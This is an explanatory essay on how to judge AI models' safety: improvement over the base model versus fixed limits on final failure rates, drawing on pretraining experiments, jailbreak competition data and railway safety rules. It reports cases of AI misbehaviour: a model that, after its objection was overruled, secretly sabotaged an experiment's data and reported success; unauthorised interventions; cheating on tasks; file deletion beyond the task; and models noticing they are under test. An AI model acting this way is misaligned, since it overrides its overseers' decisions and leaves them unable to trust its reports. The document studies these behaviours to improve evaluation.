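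The table gives misalignment rates on the article-sourced scenarios. The post-trained models had the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", the closest match to the base models' prompt. A negative gain means post-training made the model worse.

| Text about AI in the pretraining data | Base model | After post-training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AIs, added last | 73.5% | 47.5% | 26.0 |
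| Misaligned AIs, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 24.0 |
| Misaligned AIs, in midtraining | 67.2% | 46.8% | 20.4 |
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% | 3.7 |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% | −0.5 |
| Aligned AIs, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | −3.2 |
| Filtered, then aligned AIs throughout | 4.2% | 10.6% | −6.4 |
| Filtered, then aligned AIs last | 2.8% | 14.5% | −11.7 |
| Aligned AIs, added last | 0.9% | 14.4% | −13.5 |
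| Aligned AIs, in midtraining | 6.0% | 20.2% | −14.2 |
| Filtered, then aligned AIs in midtraining | 2.3% | 17.5% | −15.2 |

The model that improved most still has the worst final rate of misaligned actions, at 47.5%, which is barely better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. Another model, which got text about aligned AIs last, became 13.5 points worse but still chose the misaligned action less than a third as often as the most improved model.

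Spearman's rank correlation summarizes the whole table. Rank the models by gain and again by final safety, and let d be the difference between a model's two ranks. With n models,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 364) ÷ (11 × 120) = −0.65

A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings agree, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The figure may not hold for models other than these eleven, especially because several of the eleven share a pretraining run.

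The same model improved most and still had the highest final misalignment rate on both the article-sourced and textbook-sourced scenarios, with each of the three system prompts and with none. Differences in ability probably don't explain this, since all eleven models averaged between 45% and 49% on seven ability tests. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned models further on almost 1.9 million conversations about multiple-choice questions and programming, misalignment rates generally stayed near their post-training levels.

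A large gain isn't necessarily a bad sign. The model whose training included text about misaligned AIs throughout started out worse than the one trained on ordinary web text (50.8% against 44.7%) but finished much better (26.8% against 41.0%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

The experiment has several limits. The test asks for a choice between two written actions, which is much simpler than working with tools over many steps, something these small models can't do. Pretraining is expensive, so each recipe had only one training run. The post-training had no reinforcement learning, and its safety data covered toxic content and dangerous information, while the test covers deception and the pursuit of power. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why post-training made the best base models worse.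 More relevant safety data might have lowered every rate. Because a base model's rate reflects what it predicts an AI will do, 0.9% and 14.4% may not measure quite the same thing.

### Why the gain depends on the starting point

A model's failure rate can't fall by more than its starting value, which creates a floor effect. The base model that failed 0.9% of the scenarios could improve by at most 0.9 percentage points, while the one that failed 73.5% could improve by 26 points and still fail almost half of them.

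The floor explains why good models can't improve much, but not why they got worse. A straight line fitted to the eleven models gives

final rate ≈ 13.3 + 0.47 × starting rate

with both rates in percent. Models that started above about 25% tended to improve and models that started below it tended to deteriorate, so post-training pulled them all towards the same level and roughly halved the differences between them. Random answering can't be the whole explanation, because it would have pulled them towards 50%.

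This kind of convergence can reverse the ranking. Let s_start and s_final be the standard deviations of the starting and final rates across models, and r the correlation between the two rates. The covariance between gain and final rate is then

r × s_start × s_final − s_final²

which is positive whenever r × s_start is greater than s_final. In that case, larger gains go with worse final rates. Here r × s_start is about 26 points and s_final about 14, so the reversal is what one should expect. It occurs when models start far apart, finish closer together and mostly keep their order.

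Regression to the mean can produce a similar pattern by chance. Suppose ten base models all have a true misalignment rate of 20%, and an evaluator tests each on 200 items. The standard error is about 2.8 points, so the highest of the ten measured rates will average about 24.4%. If the evaluator then gives that model training that has no effect and tests it on new items, its expected rate is 20%, so it will appear to have improved by about 4.4 points. An evaluator who chooses models because they scored badly should therefore measure their starting rates again before training them. Chance plays little part in the table above, because the starting rates range from 0.9% to 73.5% and their standard errors are at most 2 points.

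Adjusting for the starting rate is different from subtracting it. Subtraction compares a model's final rate with its own starting rate. Adjustment compares it with the final rate that other models with a similar start would lead one to expect:

adjusted result = final rate − (13.3 + 0.47 × starting rate)

The line predicts a final rate of about 48% for the model with the largest gain, so its actual rate of 47.5% is unremarkable. For the model trained throughout on text about misaligned AIs, the line predicts about 37%, and the actual rate was 10 points lower. That model responded best to post-training, given where it started. The model trained on ordinary web text did about 7 points worse than predicted.

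With only eleven models, the line is a rough guide. Even a perfect adjustment would measure how well a model responded to training, not how safe it became. The model that ranked best after adjustment still chose the misaligned action in 26.8% of cases, more than twice the lowest final rate of any model (10.6%).

### What a large reduction leaves behind

The people an assistant deals with are affected by its remaining failures, however many more its base model would have produced. Their number is

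expected failures = requests × starting rate × (1 − relative reduction)

Suppose a base model gives harmful answers to 2% of a certain kind of request, and training cuts this by 90%, to 0.2%. If users send ten million such requests a day, the assistant still gives 20,000 harmful answers a day. Another company's base model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of the same requests, and training cuts this by 50%, to 0.05%. At the same volume, that assistant gives 5,000 harmful answers a day, a quarter as many. To get down to 100 a day, the first company would need to cut its base model's rate by 99.95%.

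Public testing already happens on this scale. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the AI security company Gray Swan's public record of its safety tests, includes a November 2026 competition in which 4,508 people tried to get 26 models to break their rules. They sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8%. The rate was 0.3% against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. Because these people were trying to cause failures, the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But with this many attempts, even a low rate means many failures. If every model had been as resistant as the best one, about 17,000 attempts would still have succeeded.

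A fixed standard also works for assistants whose base models nobody has tested. Tice and colleagues gave their scenarios to three assistants made elsewhere. With the same system prompt, the misalignment rates were 29.6% for Llama 2 7B, 13.0% for OLMo 2 7B and 13.6% for OLMo 3 7B. They don't report scores for the base models, so we can't calculate how much each assistant improved, but OLMo 3 did much better than the model Tice and colleagues made from ordinary web text.

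The limit must also account for severity. A single misalignment rate counts a slightly misleading answer and usable instructions for a weapon as one failure each. A developer might tolerate the first in 1% of conversations and the second in almost none. A limit per request also doesn't cap the total harm, because at the same failure rate, ten times as many requests produce ten times as many failures.

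### How developers and trackers state their results

Developers and outside testers judge models by thresholds, rates and comparisons with other assistants. Developers' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. For example, a company may promise to add stronger safeguards before releasing a model that could give serious help with a biological weapon. Whether a model crosses such a threshold depends on what the finished model can do, regardless of how it compares with its base model.

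System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, often compare a release with earlier ones, as Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's cards have reported substantial progress on the blackmail test that earlier Claude models failed.

Gray Swan gives attempts to get help with chemical weapons a 1.4% chance of succeeding with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the chances are 2.9% and 6.2%. On ordinary tasks, Astra cheats in 0.8% of runs and Neon in 8.0%, where cheating means finding a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still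 using. Readers can compare the two models directly using these rates, but they must decide for themselves whether 0.8% is low enough.

### "No worse than before" in railway safety

Engineers faced the choice between comparisons and fixed limits long before language models existed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) set out how railway companies should assess significant changes. A company could justify a risk by following a recognized code of practice, by comparing the changed system with a similar one, or by estimating the risk explicitly.

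The company needs a reference system for the comparison, which the regulation defines as one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level". The reference must also have similar functions, operate under similar conditions and still qualify for approval. If the new system is at least as safe, the company can accept the risk without estimating it from scratch. The comparison works because somebody has already judged the reference to be safe enough.

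A raw base model meets almost none of these conditions. It has a different function from an assistant, few people use it as one, and nobody has shown that its behavior in use is acceptable. Showing that an assistant is safer than its base model is like showing that a new train is safer than one that was never approved to carry passengers. The company's previous assistant is a much better reference, if its record was acceptable.

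To guard against gradual decline, the regulation also requires a company to consider a change together with all the safety-related changes made since the last full assessment. AI releases could decline gradually too. If a test can't detect differences of less than one point, each of ten successive models could pass as no worse than the one before, even though the tenth was almost 10 points worse than the starting model.

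Explicit estimation can use a fixed limit. Under a 2015 amendment, a company didn't have to reduce a technical risk further if a failure that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident was "highly improbable". ERA's *Highly improbable*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, defines this as at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, or one failure in a billion hours. A looser limit applied to less severe accidents. Having replaced equipment that was ten times worse doesn't help a company meet the limit.

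European AI policy has borrowed the comparative approach. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to publish summaries of their safety work where this is needed to reduce risks, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes an exception for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains three Claude models of different sizes. If the company can demonstrate that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little left to do for them. As with the railways, the company must first show that the reference model is safe.

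### Objections to fixed standards

The choice of limit is partly arbitrary. Railway engineers often use a risk matrix, a grid that classes a hazard as acceptable or unacceptable by its probability and severity. In *Is it safe enough?*, van Veen (2014) writes that a weakness of the matrix is that "you actually decide on the values in the margins yourself". A company can adjust the scale to get the answer it wants.

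Some limits have a better foundation, but it may be historical. *Regulatory Article 1230*, a British rule for military aircraft, explains that past accidents put the rate of crashes from technical causes at about 10⁻⁷ per flying hour, and that a large commercial aircraft has about 100 relevant failure conditions. Dividing that rate among the conditions allows each one a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flying hour. A fixed limit like this is a comparison with aviation's past record. AI developers have no equivalent record. They don't have an agreed unit of exposure like the flying hour, and they replace their models too often to build up decades of experience with one design.

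The measured rate also depends heavily on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined how often models cheat on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, for instance by searching the internet for the published solution. It found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts across 22 models, whereas earlier audits had found it in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful attempts. The audits covered different models, so the figures don't conflict, but the earlier results would have met a 5% limit and the later one would have exceeded it. A strict warning against cheating in the prompt lowered the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although the added instructions increased cheating in four models.

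Sometimes a result depends entirely on the meaning of one phrase. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that a test would measure its ability to play chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts without disclosing it. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out such help, and the model didn't use the program in any of five attempts. Five attempts are too few to exclude a true rate as high as 45%, but even a drop from 100% to 45% would be large. The original prompt left room for an honest misunderstanding, so it is debatable whether the first result should count as a 100% misalignment rate.

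Tice and colleagues' results show the same sensitivity. None of the eleven post-trained models would meet a limit of 10% with the prompt used in the table above, but three would when the system prompt asks for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The choice of judge and threshold can make a similar difference, though some of the effect cancels when the same judge grades two models.

Lynch and colleagues tested what models do when they object to their work. In one fictional scenario, an AI company's research agent has raised concerns about an experiment and its manager has overruled them. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In one run, it secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported success. Claude Opus 4.6 intervened in 13 of 20 runs but always told the team. Claude's misalignment rate is therefore 65% if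 every unauthorized intervention counts as misaligned and zero if only secret sabotage does.

The researchers warn against ranking models by these rates. They developed the scenario by trying it on a few models, mainly Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model may have a low rate only because nobody searched for a version that would make it misbehave. The sample is also very small, so a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%, the top of the 95% confidence interval.

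Showing that a model has a very low failure rate takes a very large test. If a model never fails on n independent items, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. A perfect score on Tice and colleagues' 4,174 scenarios would therefore show, with that confidence, that the rate is below about 0.07%. Showing that a model meets the limit of 100 failures in ten million requests would take about 300,000 items without a failure. Those items would also have to represent real use, which is harder than collecting enough of them.

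No test covers everything that users will ask of a model. A developer who had set a limit on blackmail in 2025 could now report that newer models meet it, but Lynch and colleagues found other failures in 2026 by testing new scenarios. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of the 20 sabotage runs. Once a limit depends on a particular test, developers have a reason to train for it, which is why Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private.

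Outsiders also need enough access to check whether a developer has met its standard. METR, an organization that evaluates AI risks, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, relying only on the report itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes this work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

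### Matching the result to the decision

These objections are reasons to set limits carefully and test against them in several ways. They don't make improvement over the base model a substitute, because a release decision concerns the finished assistant. Other decisions need other results:

| Decision | Result that can support it |
|---|---|
| Keep or drop a training step | Gain over the checkpoint just before that step |
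| Choose a training method for one base model | Gain or final rate, which give the same order |
| Choose which pretrained model to build on | Final rates after the same post-training |
| Replace the current assistant | Difference from the current assistant on the same tests |
| Release an assistant at all | Final rate against a limit, with expected use and severity |
| Publish a base model's weights | The base model's own rate under prompts that bring out its worst behavior |

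The model that got text about aligned AIs last shows why a developer may need more than one of these results. Its rate rose from 0.9% to 14.4%, a problem the final rate alone wouldn't have revealed. The rise is a good reason to change the post-training, perhaps by adding examples about deception and the pursuit of power, but it is no reason to prefer the model whose rate fell from 73.5% to 47.5%. Under a 10% limit with the same prompt, the developer would release neither model and would do better to repair the first one's post-training.
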